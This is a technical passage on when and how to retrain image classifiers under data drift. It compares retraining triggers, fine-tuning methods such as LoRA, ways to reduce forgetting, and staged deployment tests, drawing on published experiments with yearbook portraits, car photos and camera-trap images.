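Böther, Robroek and colleagues tested this on the yearbook portraits. Their system, which *Modyn* (2023) describes as a platform for continuous training, retrained a small convolutional network whenever a trigger fired. Each retraining started from the previous weights and used only the portraits that had arrived since the last one. Every policy therefore trained on the same number of portraits, so they measured overhead by the number of retrainings. They averaged accuracy over time for whichever model was in use.

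| Trigger | Retrainings | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 75 | 93.1 |
| Every three years | 26 | 92.8 |
| Drift alarm with automatic threshold | 14 | 92.7 |
| Drift alarm with fixed threshold | 8 | 90.1 |
| Same alarm with a wider comparison window | 3 | 88.0 |

The alarms compared embeddings of new and old portraits. The automatic version fired when the latest difference was in the top 5% of the previous 15, and it nearly matched the three-year schedule with about half as many retrainings. The fixed-threshold version retrained on portraits up to 1968, shortly before the accuracy of older models fell. But Böther and colleagues tried many settings on the same portraits and show only some, so a team that has to choose its settings in advance may do worse.

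Retraining when measured accuracy fell below a threshold also worked, but the results were sensitive to the threshold chosen. On the portraits, a threshold of 80% triggered retraining slightly later than one of 85% and produced a better model. On a dataset of research-paper titles, a threshold of 75% led to 154 retrainings, while one of 70% led to only 12.

In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) found a stronger case for fixed schedules, but did not test them on images. He used a linear classifier and artificial streams of 10,000 items, and introduced label-rule drift by changing the labelling rule from the halfway point. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. The table shows average accuracy after the drift began.

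| Trigger | Sudden drift (%) | Gradual drift (%) | Recurring drift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Error rate above a threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| ADWIN alarm | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| No retraining | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

Scheduled retraining worked better than the alarms even after sudden drift, where an alarm should help most. The error-threshold alarm wasted between 66% and 77% of its retrainings before the drift began. Its threshold was 27%, while the normal error rate was about 24%. The program measured the error rate over only 200 items, which gives a standard error of 3 points, so chance alone would often push the measurement over the threshold. ADWIN retrained too rarely under gradual drift, using only 30% of its allowed retrainings. These results are stronger evidence against badly tuned alarms under a strict limit on retraining than against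 alarms in general. When the rule switched back and forth every 1,000 items, the alarms did slightly better than the schedule, but the difference could be due to chance.

A retraining schedule can also fail if retraining is too slow. In one of Dasari's settings, retraining was due every 500 items but took 520 items to finish. The program could not run two retrainings at once, so it skipped every second one and updated the model about 10 times instead of 20.

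Drift alarms can reduce computation if they fire at the right times. In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025) measured the energy used to maintain models that predict failures in data centres. The models were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and used tables of measurements, not images. Compared with retraining on a fixed schedule, the best alarm for each dataset reduced energy use by about 6% for disk failures at Backblaze, 44% for failed jobs at Alibaba and 8% for failed jobs at Google, without losing accuracy.

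No single alarm achieved this on all three datasets. The best alarm for the Google data compared all the input features, but it never fired on the Alibaba data, so the model there did as badly as one that was never retrained. The best alarm for the Alibaba and Backblaze data compared only the most important features. On the Google data, it fired so often that it used more energy than daily retraining. The savings were also tiny in absolute terms, since a year of daily retraining on the Google data would use about 3 kilowatt-hours. They would matter more for a large vision model, although labelling may still cost more than electricity.

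Another practical advantage of schedules is that people can plan for them. Pham and colleagues report that experts in industry prefer to label many items in one session at a convenient time, whereas some alarm systems require single labels on demand.

### Retraining when the benefit exceeds the cost

A drift alarm goes off regardless of how much retraining costs or whether the drift affects the images that users submit. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) was an early attempt to account for both. Its method, CARA, gives more weight to a model's errors on labelled data similar to current users' requests. For an interface model used only on shopping apps, errors on redesigned banking apps would count for little. CARA retrains the model when the estimated loss passes the threshold that would have minimised total cost on past data.

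CARA was tested on three real datasets, none containing images, and compared with retraining whenever ADWIN signaled drift. The results are averages over a range of retraining costs.

| Dataset | CARA: retrainings | ADWIN: retrainings | CARA: accuracy (%) | ADWIN: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.4 | 20.0 | 68 | 72 |
| Flight delays | 27.7 | 24.0 | 60 | 62 |
| Forest types | 16.6 | 43.2 | 66 | 80 |

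CARA's average accuracy was lower than ADWIN's on all three datasets, although the paper's abstract reports better accuracy than the drift detectors. CARA's total cost was also lower, at 6% to 26% above the best possible with hindsight, compared with 74% to 286% for ADWIN. Part of that advantage comes from the scoring, because the total includes the same estimate of loss that CARA minimises. On the forest-type data, CARA retrained 27 fewer times than ADWIN but was 14 points less accurate, and a team would have to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

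Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, instead forecast the accuracy of models that have not been trained yet. They divide the cost of retraining by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. Suppose retraining costs 2,000 dollars, and a model labels 10,000 screenshots a week, with each error costing 50 cents. A week of only wrong labels would cost 5,000 dollars, so the ratio is 2,000 / 5,000 = 0.4. Retraining pays for itself if the weekly reductions in error rate over the coming weeks add up to more than 0.4. A reduction of 5 percentage points for 10 weeks, for example, adds up to 0.5.

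The method forecasts the improvement from retraining by fitting a simple regression to the results of a few past models. The regression uses the dates of the training and test data, the gap between them, and a summary of how far the data have shifted. Because such forecasts are uncertain, the method compares pessimistic estimates of the total cost with and without retraining. It had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, including iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, where it closed a little over half of the gap between the best competing method and the best possible decisions. That result rests on only three trials, and wildlife photographs do not test how the method handles redesigns. A team may be able to predict the next redesign better from an app maker's release plans than from a trend in past accuracy.

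### Recent images or the full history

Training on a window of recent data gives new designs more influence than training on the full history. Suppose a team labels the same number of screenshots every day and an app changes completely. Ten days later, the new design makes up 17% of a 60-day window but only 1% of a three-year history. But the full history has more examples, and it keeps rare designs and older app versions that some users still have.

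The right choice also depends on the kind of drift. After appearance drift, old images do little harm if the model is large enough to learn both designs. After label-rule drift, training on the full history teaches the model two contradictory rules unless the team first relabels or removes the affected images. Training on a short window of recent images excludes them automatically, but it also excludes every old image whose label is still correct.

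In the data-centre study, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues found that retraining on a sliding window of recent data used up to 25% less energy than retraining on the full history. With the window, accuracy was the same on the Backblaze data, about 1% higher on Alibaba, and up to 1.5% lower on Google. The Google data covered only 29 days, so the model may still have needed more examples of every kind.

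Large vision models show more clearly what old data contribute. In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) added dates to 12.7 billion captioned images from 2014 to 2022 and updated CLIP models year by year on subsets of them. They tested how often each model matched an image with its caption. The table shows their results for one large subset, with each method's total computing relative to the methods that used the least.

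| Starting weights | Images for each update | Computing | Earlier years (%) | Same year (%) | Later years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | New only | 1 | 52.6 | 58.4 | 41.1 |
| Old | New, plus up to as many older ones | 1 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 41.4 |
| Old | All | 1 | 62.1 | 57.3 | 41.2 |
| Old | All | 1.5 | 63.0 | 57.8 | 41.2 |
| Random | All | 4 | 64.3 | 58.6 | 41.8 |

Training only on new images gave nearly the best score for the current year, but the model did much worse on earlier years. Mixing in older images, sampled equally from each past year, recovered most of that loss without extra computing. This method, called replay, is a good default for interface models because it limits forgetting while keeping new designs to at least half of the training images.

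None of the methods made much difference on later years, where all scores were within a point of each other. Training on old images can preserve what a model has learned but does not prepare it for designs introduced later.

Models seem to need updates more for designed objects than for most other things. Garg and colleagues compared OpenAI's CLIP models, trained on data up to 2020, with models trained on newer data. On images of everyday categories with known dates, the OpenAI models did about 1% worse on average but about 4% worse on motor vehicles.

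### Old weights or new ones

Starting from the old weights saves computation, but it can leave a model less accurate than one trained from scratch on the same images. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) demonstrated this by training one network on half of a dataset until it stopped improving, and then on the whole dataset. A second network, trained on the whole dataset from random weights, did better on test images. The gap was larger when the first round used a smaller share of the data, so a team that adds a few new screenshots to a large collection should lose less accuracy than one that doubles its dataset. Logistic regression, a linear method, lost no significant accuracy, so findings from linear models may not apply here.

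Researchers relate this problem to a loss of plasticity, a network's ability to learn from new data. *FIRE* (2026) lists several suspected causes, including weak changes in the learned features and the lasting effects of small or badly labelled early datasets. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that the loss is less of a problem when the data change gradually, while most earlier experiments switched abruptly between tasks.

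Several simple remedies reduce the gap, though none works for every network. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) repeated the half-then-all experiment with 100 passes through the data in each stage. Penalizing large weights made most small networks more accurate than training from scratch did, but it did not help VGG-16, a larger image network. Resetting the last layer, or shrinking all the weights and adding noise, worked well for VGG-16 but helped the small networks only slightly.

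Another remedy is to raise the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, so a model that continues training at the low rate can hardly change its old weights. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) found that raising and lowering the rate in cycles reduces the damage. Garg and colleagues likewise got their best results by returning to the original maximum rate for every yearly update. A lower maximum gave worse results on both old and new tests.

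With such a schedule, starting from old weights lowered accuracy only slightly in their experiments. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a model trained on all the data at once scored 80.9%. Another model, which received the data in eight portions and trained each time on everything received so far, scored 80.0%. The portions were random, so the test measures the effect of old weights without drift.

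In the yearly updates, retraining from scratch took about 2.7 times as much compute as continued training on all images, which came within about a point of its scores on the dated tests. With equal compute on a smaller dataset of Flickr images, models that continued from old weights scored 60.2% on the current year, while models that restarted from random weights for each update scored 41.4%.

For routine updates of a large model, fine-tuning the old weights with replay is better than training from scratch. A small detector takes little compute to train, so the team can try both and keep whichever version does better on recent designs. If many old labels turn out to be wrong, training from scratch is safer because the old weights may still reflect those errors.

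### How an update can make a model worse

Retraining too soon after a sudden redesign leaves the model with too few examples of the new design. After a drift alarm, the RAR system in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) therefore retrains only when labels are available for 70% of a planned training window and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. Until then, it alerts a person and keeps the old model running.

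This caution delays the update. With the default window of 2,700 items and labels that arrive 800 items late, retraining can start about 2,690 items after the drift begins. Testing the new model takes another 3,700 items. At 500 screenshots a day, the update would be complete nearly 13 days after the drift begins, and another redesign could arrive before then. Updating only part of the model, the subject of the next section, needs fewer examples.

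A short training window leaves out designs that return after a long gap. A model trained on screenshots from the last 60 days, for example, has no examples of holiday themes when they come back in December. *An Efficient Model Maintenance Approach for MLOps* (Majidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2024) proposes storing old models and reusing one when new data resembles its training data. In tests on five time series, without images, this method performed about as well as regular retraining and used one-eighth of the computing time. Compared with retraining after alarms, it saved only about 12% of the computing time. A model stored last December would recognise the holiday theme but miss every redesign since then. Training on last December's screenshots along with recent ones avoids that problem.

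Faulty new labels are more dangerous, because retraining spreads the mistake to the model's predictions. If annotators misread a new rule on deceptive design, the retrained model will repeat their error. A test set labeled by the same annotators would not reveal the error, and the faulty model would score higher than a correct one. A second group should therefore label part of the test set independently.

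An update can also raise average accuracy while breaking cases that users rely on. Suppose the old model is right on 900 of 1,000 test screens and the new one on 920. The new model might have corrected 50 errors and introduced 30 new ones. If 20 of the new errors are on payment pages, users may consider the new model worse despite the 2-point gain.

### Testing the new model beside the old one

A team can find the errors an update introduces by running the old and updated models on the same labelled images and comparing the results image by image. The test images should include a random sample of recent screens, older designs still in use, and a fixed list of screens that must work. The team can then set a separate limit on new errors for each group, such as none on the fixed list, and reject an update that exceeds any limit, even if its average score is higher.

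The same comparison shows whether the average gain could be due to chance. Only images on which exactly one model is right provide evidence about which is better. If the new model alone is right on a images and the old model alone on b, the test statistic is

z = (a − b) / √(a + b).

In the example, z = (50 − 30) / √80 = 2.2, and two equally good models would produce a value at least this high only about 1% of the time. Sadeghian and colleagues require only z ≥ 1 before a new model permanently replaces the old one, a threshold that equally good models would pass about 16% of the time.

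Stored test images may not represent current use, so the next step is a shadow test. The old and new models process the same live screenshots, but users receive only the old model's answers. For a GUI agent, a shadow test can compare only individual steps, because each click determines the next screen. Testing the new agent on whole tasks would require a separate copy of the app.

After that, the team can release the new model to a small share of users (a canary release). RAR first sends 20% of the items to the new model and then all of them, keeping the old model ready. RAR switches back if the new model is less accurate by more than a set margin, if it does worse than always choosing the most common label, or if the incoming data look corrupted.

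While labels are missing, RAR stops the release early only if the new model disagrees with the old one and gives every item the same label when the old model's answers still vary. Disagreement alone is not enough reason to switch back, because after a rule change, a correct new model should disagree with the old one on every affected screen.

Experimental support for such tests is mixed. Sadeghian and colleagues compared RAR with six other policies on 13 streams of tabular data. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than that for a single wrong prediction, removing the staged release improved the overall result on 11 streams, because the tests delayed useful updates. At higher retraining penalties, RAR beat alarm-triggered retraining, regular retraining and no retraining on four streams, each within a limited range of penalties. It also retrained much less often before any real drift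 had occurred.

The scoring weights every error equally, so it doesn't reflect the main reason for a staged release, which is to catch a few severe errors before they reach all users. A team whose model only sorts screenshots for research could reasonably skip the live stages. If the model clicks buttons on payment pages, a delay of several days is easier to justify.

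## Fine-tuning part of the model

A team that fine-tunes only a small part of a model needs fewer labelled examples and less computation than full retraining requires, but the unchanged part still reflects older designs. The result depends on which part the team changes and whether the old backbone still picks up the details that distinguish the new designs.

### Four amounts of change

The table shows how many values each option trains in a small vision transformer with 12 layers, embeddings of 384 numbers and 190 classes. The counts include only the large weight matrices.

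| What changes | Values trained | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier layer | 73,000 | 0.3% |
| LoRA at rank 8 on all attention matrices | 295,000 | 1.4% |
| Last two layers | 3.5 million | 17% |
| Every weight | 21 million | 100% |

Training only the classifier layer takes the least compute, because the team can compute each image's embedding once, store it and reuse it throughout training. *CIFNet* (2025) describes a method of this kind and notes that a fixed backbone also keeps the embeddings of earlier classes unchanged when new classes are added. But if the backbone gives a flat button and a text panel almost the same embedding, no classifier layer can tell them apart.

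The other three options change the embeddings themselves. LoRA adds small matrices to existing ones, in this case the attention matrices, which determine how the transformer relates image patches to each other. Tuning some layers changes their original weights and freezes the other layers. Tuning every weight allows the largest change but is the riskiest option when examples are few. GUI agents can learn from rewards for successful actions as well as from labels, but their developers still have to choose among the same options.

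### How LoRA works

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed the method for large language models. A layer normally multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W₀ and adds a correction:

h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx.

The matrix A has r rows and k columns, so it condenses the k input numbers to r numbers. B has d rows and r columns and expands them to d outputs. Training changes only A and B. For a 384-by-384 matrix at rank r = 8, they contain

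8 × (384 + 384) = 6,144 values,

compared with 384 × 384 = 147,456 in the full matrix, or about 4%. B starts with zeros, so the model initially gives the same answers as before. The constant α sets the strength of the correction.

In exchange for the small size, every change to the layer's output must be a combination of at most r patterns. Hu and colleagues suspected that adapting a model takes only a few such patterns, and found that one or two could be enough for GPT-3, a language model. Their experiments don't show how many a vision model needs to adapt to a redesign.

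After training, a team can add (α/r)BA to W₀ once and use the sum as an ordinary weight matrix, so the model runs no slower. It can also keep a small file for each update and subtract the correction to return to the earlier model. For GPT-3, LoRA reduced this file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Hu and colleagues found that training sped up by only about a quarter, because each example still has to pass through the whole network.

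### Which layers to tune

*Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) found that tuning one small block of layers often works better than tuning all of them, and the best block depends on how the data changed. For blurred or noisy images, tuning only the early layers could beat tuning the whole model. Early layers mostly respond to simple features such as edges and textures, which blur and noise affect directly. Finding the best block takes several training runs. An automatic selection rule consistently did better than full fine-tuning, but not as well as tuning the best block.

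By the same reasoning, label-rule drift should require changes near the output, because the images stay the same. Lamaakal and colleagues therefore designed SemReWrite to keep the backbone frozen and learn a revised definition through rank-8 updates, using 1 to 16 relabelled images per changed concept. It is harder to tell which layers need to change after a redesign. Removing a button's border changes the edges in the image, but recognising the button may depend on its text and position, which later layers combine.

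No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared fine-tuning early, middle and late layers on images in date order. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of models that adapt during use, suggests as a direction for research adapting early layers to low-level changes and later layers to changes of meaning. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), which studies updates without labels, found that the best part of the model to change depends on the kind of shift.

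Full fine-tuning may also disturb later layers more than necessary. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) measured attention entropy, which is high when a layer spreads its attention over many patches. On pet photographs with a high learning rate, full fine-tuning reduced entropy in layer 12 by 20%, and LoRA by 12%. On satellite images, LoRA increased entropy, so it does not always cause a milder version of the same change.

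### Full and partial updates on wildlife cameras

The most relevant recent test of partial updates under natural change is *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026). Jeon, Tian and colleagues collected pictures from 546 wildlife cameras, each fixed in one place while the seasons, plants and animals around it changed. They divided the pictures into periods of at least 30 days, fine-tuned BioCLIP 2 on all periods up to a given point and tested it on the next. BioCLIP 2 can recognise over 800,000 species without further training. The table shows results for 20 cameras, with every species weighted equally.

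| Fine-tuning | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8 |
| Every weight, ordinary loss | 53.2 |
| LoRA, balanced loss | 82.2 |
| LoRA, balanced loss, with pictures from all periods | 90.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning of every weight made the model much worse than leaving it alone. One reason is that the two most common species at a camera make up about 71% of its pictures on average, so the model learns to favour them. The balanced loss corrects for this by including the number of training pictures of each species, n, when it turns the scores s into probabilities:

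p(y) = n_y exp(s_y) / Σ n_c exp(s_c).

During training, the counts already make common species more probable, so the scores don't have to favour them. After training, the model uses the scores alone. The same correction should help an interface model whose new screenshots contain thousands of text labels and only a few QR codes.

The two fine-tuned models differ in their loss as well as in the use of LoRA, so the 29-point gap between them cannot be attributed to LoRA alone. In a separate comparison that used training pictures from all periods, LoRA scored 86.0% with the ordinary loss and full fine-tuning scored 85.9%. With the balanced loss, LoRA scored 90.3% and full fine-tuning 85.1%. Two other small add-ons did no better than full fine-tuning with the ordinary loss.

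Jeon and colleagues write that the combination consistently beats the untouched model, but it did worse on 5 of the 20 cameras in their results. On eight cameras with more than a year of pictures, they stopped the updates at different points. Models frozen after a quarter of the periods averaged 73.1% on later pictures, below the untouched model's 76.2%, while those frozen after three quarters reached 82.7%. The comparison is rough because models frozen later were tested on fewer periods, but it suggests that a first update based on little data can make the model worse.

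### Forgetting and how to reduce it

Fine-tuning lowers the loss on new images, but the weights it changes also affect the model's answers on old ones. The resulting drop in accuracy on older data is called forgetting. LoRA does not prevent it, since adding a correction to a frozen matrix still changes the layer's output for every image. On ten of the wildlife cameras, the model fine-tuned with LoRA on all periods scored 88.3%, compared with 82.5% for the untouched model. When the test also included species with fewer than ten pictures in a period, the fine-tuned model scored 66.8% and the untouched model 73.1%. Fine-tuning had probably made the model worse at recognising species it rarely saw in training.

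Replaying old examples is the most direct remedy, and it recovered most of the accuracy that the yearly CLIP updates had lost on data from earlier years. But the team has to keep the old images, and their labels must still be correct.

A second remedy limits how far the weights move. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = loss on new images + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)².

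Here θᵢ is a weight, and Fᵢ estimates how strongly changing that weight would affect the model's answers on old data. Changing a weight by 0.1 adds 0.05λ to the loss if Fᵢ = 10, but only 0.0005λ if Fᵢ = 0.1. The model therefore learns new designs mainly by changing weights that matter little for old ones.

Other methods instead limit how much fine-tuning changes the model's outputs. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that this consistently improved accuracy on satellite images from later dates and from countries absent from the training data. The test combines both changes, so its results can't be used to separate the benefit for later dates from the benefit for new countries.

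The third remedy is to average the old and new weights after fine-tuning:

θ = wθ_old + (1 − w)θ_new.

If fine-tuning moved a weight from 1.0 to 2.0 and the original weight's share of the average, w, is 0.3, the average is 1.7. With LoRA, averaging multiplies the correction BA by 1 − w, so a team can weaken an update without training again. Jeon and colleagues found that averaging could recover accuracy on some cameras where fine-tuning had reduced it. However, they chose w using the test results, which a team cannot do for future images.

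Averaging does not reliably improve a model's accuracy on future data. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, combined the weights of models from successive periods and tested the combined models on later data, including yearbook portraits, satellite images and news articles. No combination consistently beat the latest model, and neither did EWC. The study measured only accuracy on later data, so averaging may still help preserve accuracy on old designs.

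### Yearly updates of a car model

Lin and colleagues used the car dataset CaMiT to compare three ways of updating a small backbone each year. They started with a backbone trained on unlabelled car photographs from 2005 to 2007.

- **Mixed images:** The backbone trained on 200,000 images from the new year and up to 1.7 million from earlier years. It learned without labels, by giving altered copies of the same photograph similar embeddings.
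- **Yearly LoRA:** The backbone stayed frozen, and rank-8 LoRA matrices trained on the current year's labelled photographs, continuing from the previous year's matrices.
- **Both:** LoRA trained on the labelled photographs from all years so far, on top of the backbone updated with mixed images.

Every case used the simple classifier from the earlier CaMiT tests, with class averages from a single year of labelled photographs. The table also includes LoRA trained only once, on photographs from 2007.

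| Update | Average (%) | Same-year (%) | Backward (%) | Forward (%) | GPU hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 65.9 | 54.0 | 56.6 | 0 |
| LoRA once, on 2007 | 64.9 | 75.7 | 62.6 | 65.8 | no yearly update |
| Mixed images | 58.3 | 69.0 | 59.9 | 55.4 | 18 |
| Yearly LoRA | 76.5 | 88.3 | 80.4 | 71.1 | 0.3 |
| Both | 78.5 | 90.2 | 82.5 | 73.0 | more than 18 |

Updating with mixed images raised average accuracy from 55.9% to 58.3% because accuracy on past years rose by 5.9 points. Forward accuracy fell from 56.6% to 55.4%, so Lin and colleagues' statement that accuracy improved both backward and forward is not true of this method. In later updates, new photographs made up only about a tenth of the mix, compared with at least half in the yearly CLIP updates with replay. This small share may have limited what the backbone learned about new designs.

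Yearly LoRA did far better than training on mixed images, and needed about 5 GPU hours over 16 updates, compared with 288. But only the LoRA updates used labels, so the comparison doesn't show that LoRA itself is the better way to train. Training LoRA once on labels from 2007, without any newer photographs, raised the average by 9.0 points, and the yearly updates added another 11.6.

Most of the 11.6-point average gain came from past years. Yearly LoRA beat LoRA trained once by 17.8 points on past years, 12.6 on the same year and 5.3 on future years. An operator whose model only processes new photographs would therefore see a much smaller improvement than the average suggests.

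Yearly LoRA used no replay, but forgetting did not outweigh these gains. Each year's photographs still include old cars, which act as a natural form of replay. New screenshots may contain no old designs, so a team that needs its interface model to handle older versions should add replay.

Combining the two methods gained another 2.0 points on average and 1.9 on future years. The combined version used both a newer backbone and more labelled photographs for each LoRA update, so the gain could come from either. For most teams, the gain would hardly justify the extra 18 GPU hours a year.

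A larger backbone did not help either. With yearly LoRA, the larger version of the car backbone averaged 75.3%, slightly less than the small version, and CLIP matched the small version at 76.5%.

### Updating class averages

The experiments so far built a new classifier from each year's photographs alone. A classifier can instead keep a running average for each class and update it as images arrive:

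new average = (n_old × old average + n_new × average of new images) / (n_old + n_new).

Suppose one number in the embedding averages 2.0 over 300 old images of a car and 4.0 over 100 new ones. The updated average is (300 × 2.0 + 100 × 4.0) / 400 = 2.5. The same calculation applies to every number in the embedding. The team needs to store only the average embedding and the image count for each class, and can delete the old images.

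In CaMiT, the small backbone with LoRA trained once, on 2007 data, had an average accuracy of 64.9%. Using running averages in the classifier raised this to 71.4%. Accuracy reached 76.5% when LoRA was trained every year and the classifier used averages from a single year. With equally simple classifiers, updating the backbone helped more than accumulating images in the classifier.

Running averages react slowly to a redesign. If a class has the same number of images each year, the newest year has a weight of one half after two years but only one tenth after ten. A team can speed this up by giving old images less weight. If the 300 old images count as 150, the average in the example becomes 2.8 instead of 2.5.

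A single average also describes a class poorly when old and new designs look very different. The average of bordered and flat buttons may lie in a region of the embedding space with few buttons of either kind. Using a separate average for each style, both labelled "button", would solve this.

### RanPAC step by step

RanPAC, the method of McDonnell and colleagues, also builds on totals for each class but learns a more capable classifier from them. It works as follows:

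1. Train a small add-on such as LoRA on the first batch of labelled images, then freeze it with the backbone. This step is optional.
2. Create a matrix W of random numbers and never change it. It expands each embedding f from, for example, 384 numbers to 10,000.
3. Apply a nonlinear function φ, such as replacing negative values with zero. This gives the expanded embedding h = φ(Wᵀf).
4. For each labelled image, add h to a running total for its class. These totals form the columns of a matrix C. Also add the products of all pairs of numbers in h to a matrix G, so that G = Σ hhᵀ.
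5. Calculate the classifier's weights as (G + λI)⁻¹C, where I is the identity matrix and λ keeps the weights from becoming too large. Choose λ by testing several values on held-back images.
6. For a new image, multiply its expanded embedding by these weights and choose the class with the highest score.

The random numbers combine the original features in many ways, so that a simple linear classifier can separate classes it could not separate before. The numbers themselves contain no information about cars or buttons. McDonnell and colleagues found that without the nonlinear function, even a very large expansion brought no benefit. Lin and colleagues omit the function from their written formula, but they used the original program, which presumably includes it.

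All cars have wheels and windows, so the average embeddings of different car classes resemble each other. Multiplying by the inverse of G corrects for this by reducing the weight of features that many classes share. In an example without the random expansion, this step alone raised accuracy on the training images from 64% to 75%.

G and C are sums, so the order of the images does not matter. Updating them year by year gives the same classifier as training on all the images at once, so the method cannot forget earlier images. For the same reason, it gives recent images no extra weight. A team can store separate sums for each year and give the older ones less weight, but each copy of G takes about 400 megabytes at standard precision.

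The sums also make label-rule drift easy to handle, provided the team has kept the embeddings. If a new rule changes an image's label from "acceptable" to "deceptive", the team subtracts the image's h from the "acceptable" column of C and adds it to the "deceptive" column. G stays the same because it doesn't depend on labels. Recalculating the weights in step 5 then gives the same classifier as training with the corrected labels.

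The table shows average accuracy in CaMiT, with LoRA trained once on photographs from 2007. FeCAM stores the spread of each class as well as its average, and RanDumb uses a different random expansion.

| Classifier | Small backbone (%) | Larger backbone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Averages from one year | 64.9 | 66.0 |
| Running averages | 71.4 | 72.1 |
| FeCAM | 85.6 | 81.5 |
| RanDumb | 83.1 | 84.2 |
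| RanPAC | 86.6 | 87.8 |

A yearly update takes three to five minutes with any of these methods. RanPAC adds about 102 million stored numbers, nearly five times as many as the small backbone has weights. It also depends heavily on the first step. Without LoRA, it scored only 72.7% on the small backbone, while RanDumb scored 82.2%. Lin and colleagues do not explain why.

### More images or newer images

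RanPAC scores 86.6%, which is 21.7 points higher than using averages from a single year. Switching from single-year to running averages changes only the amount of data and accounts for 6.5 of those points. The other 15.2 come from the better classifier, which may also benefit from having more data. This breakdown does not show how much the newest photographs contribute.

The average also favours methods that accumulate data, because 136 of the 289 combinations of training and test year test a classifier on an earlier year. An accumulating classifier has been trained on all the training images from that earlier year, while a single-year classifier has seen none of them. Lin and colleagues confirm that the improvement is particularly large on past years and shrinks for tests further into the future.

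Even so, forward accuracy must have improved. If RanPAC on the small backbone had made no errors on past and current years, its 86.6% average would still require a forward accuracy of 71.5%. Single-year averages reached 65.8%, so the gain is at least 5.7 points. The 71.5% minimum is also slightly above yearly LoRA's 71.1%.

A test with equal numbers of images would separate the effect of quantity from that of recency. For example, researchers could test four classifiers on photographs from 2020. Three would train on 200 images per car model, the first using images from 2012, the second from 2019, and the third evenly from all years up to 2019. The fourth would train on every image up to 2019. The difference in accuracy between the first and second would measure the effect of recency, although it would include the effect of car models launched in between. The difference between the third and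 fourth would measure the effect of quantity. CaMiT contains enough photographs of many car models for this test.

### When the backbone is out of date

A partial update is enough if the frozen backbone still produces embeddings that separate the current classes. A team can check this by training a new classifier on recent labelled images without changing the backbone. Suppose accuracy on current screenshots is 80% with the old classifier, 91% with a new classifier on the same backbone, and 92% with a model fine-tuned using LoRA. The old classifier then accounts for 11 of the 12 percentage points of recoverable loss. If the new classifier reached only 83%, the backbone would be the main problem.

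The check needs a capable classifier. In CaMiT, the small version of DINOv2, kept frozen, reached 66.4% with RanPAC but averaged only 20.9% with single-year averages. The lower result alone would suggest that the model's embeddings contain little information about car models.

A frozen backbone limits accuracy more on some subjects than on others. McDonnell and colleagues compared RanPAC with full fine-tuning on all the data at once. RanPAC scored 90.3% on a standard set of bird photographs, and full fine-tuning scored 90.5%. On car photographs, RanPAC scored 77.7% and full fine-tuning 86.9%. The backbone had apparently learned enough about birds from general-purpose training, but too little about the details that distinguish cars. Interface elements may be more like the cars, since general photo collections contain few labelled screenshots.

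If an object detector such as Faster R-CNN no longer proposes regions for flat buttons, a new classifier layer cannot recover them, so the team also needs to check how many of the missed buttons had a proposed region. If most had none, the update must include the part of the model that proposes regions, and perhaps the backbone too.

A steady fall in accuracy, even with new classifiers each year, is another sign that the backbone is out of date, as in the earlier CaMiT results. LoRA is the sensible first response because it takes little compute and is easy to undo. If LoRA also falls short of full fine-tuning despite enough labelled examples, the team should update more of the backbone or replace it with a newer one.

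Any change to the backbone makes stored class averages and RanPAC's sums outdated, because they describe embeddings that the model no longer produces. *One Adapter, One Pass* (2026) estimates how the embeddings have moved and corrects the stored sums, while a penalty during training keeps the movement small. The correction is exact only if the movement is linear. *Data-Free Reservoir Features for Efficient Long-Horizon Cold-Start Continual Learning* (2026) found that methods that rely on such corrections lose accuracy sharply over sequences of 50 or 100 updates. A team that has kept its labelled images can avoid the problem by running them through the new backbone and recalculating the sums.

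## Updating with few labels or none

After appearance drift, the old labels still hold, so a model only has to learn what the known classes look like now. New images contain some of that information even without labels. Test-time adaptation uses it by updating the deployed model on the images users submit. This avoids labelling, but nothing corrects the model when it learns something wrong.

### Three ways to adapt without labels

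The simplest way is to re-estimate normalisation statistics. Many image networks have layers that subtract a feature's average μ and divide by its standard deviation σ:

x′ = (x − μ) / σ.

Both values normally stay fixed after training. Suppose a brightness feature averaged 8 on the light screens used in training and averages 2 on a new dark theme. Subtracting the old μ then puts typical values far below zero, in a range the later layers rarely received during training. Recomputing μ from a batch of new screens centers the values on zero again.

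The new average also depends on which classes are in the batch. If a feature is 5 for buttons and 1 for text, a balanced batch averages 3, and subtracting that average leaves buttons at 2 and text at -2. In a batch of buttons alone the average is 5, so every button ends up at zero and the feature no longer helps identify it.

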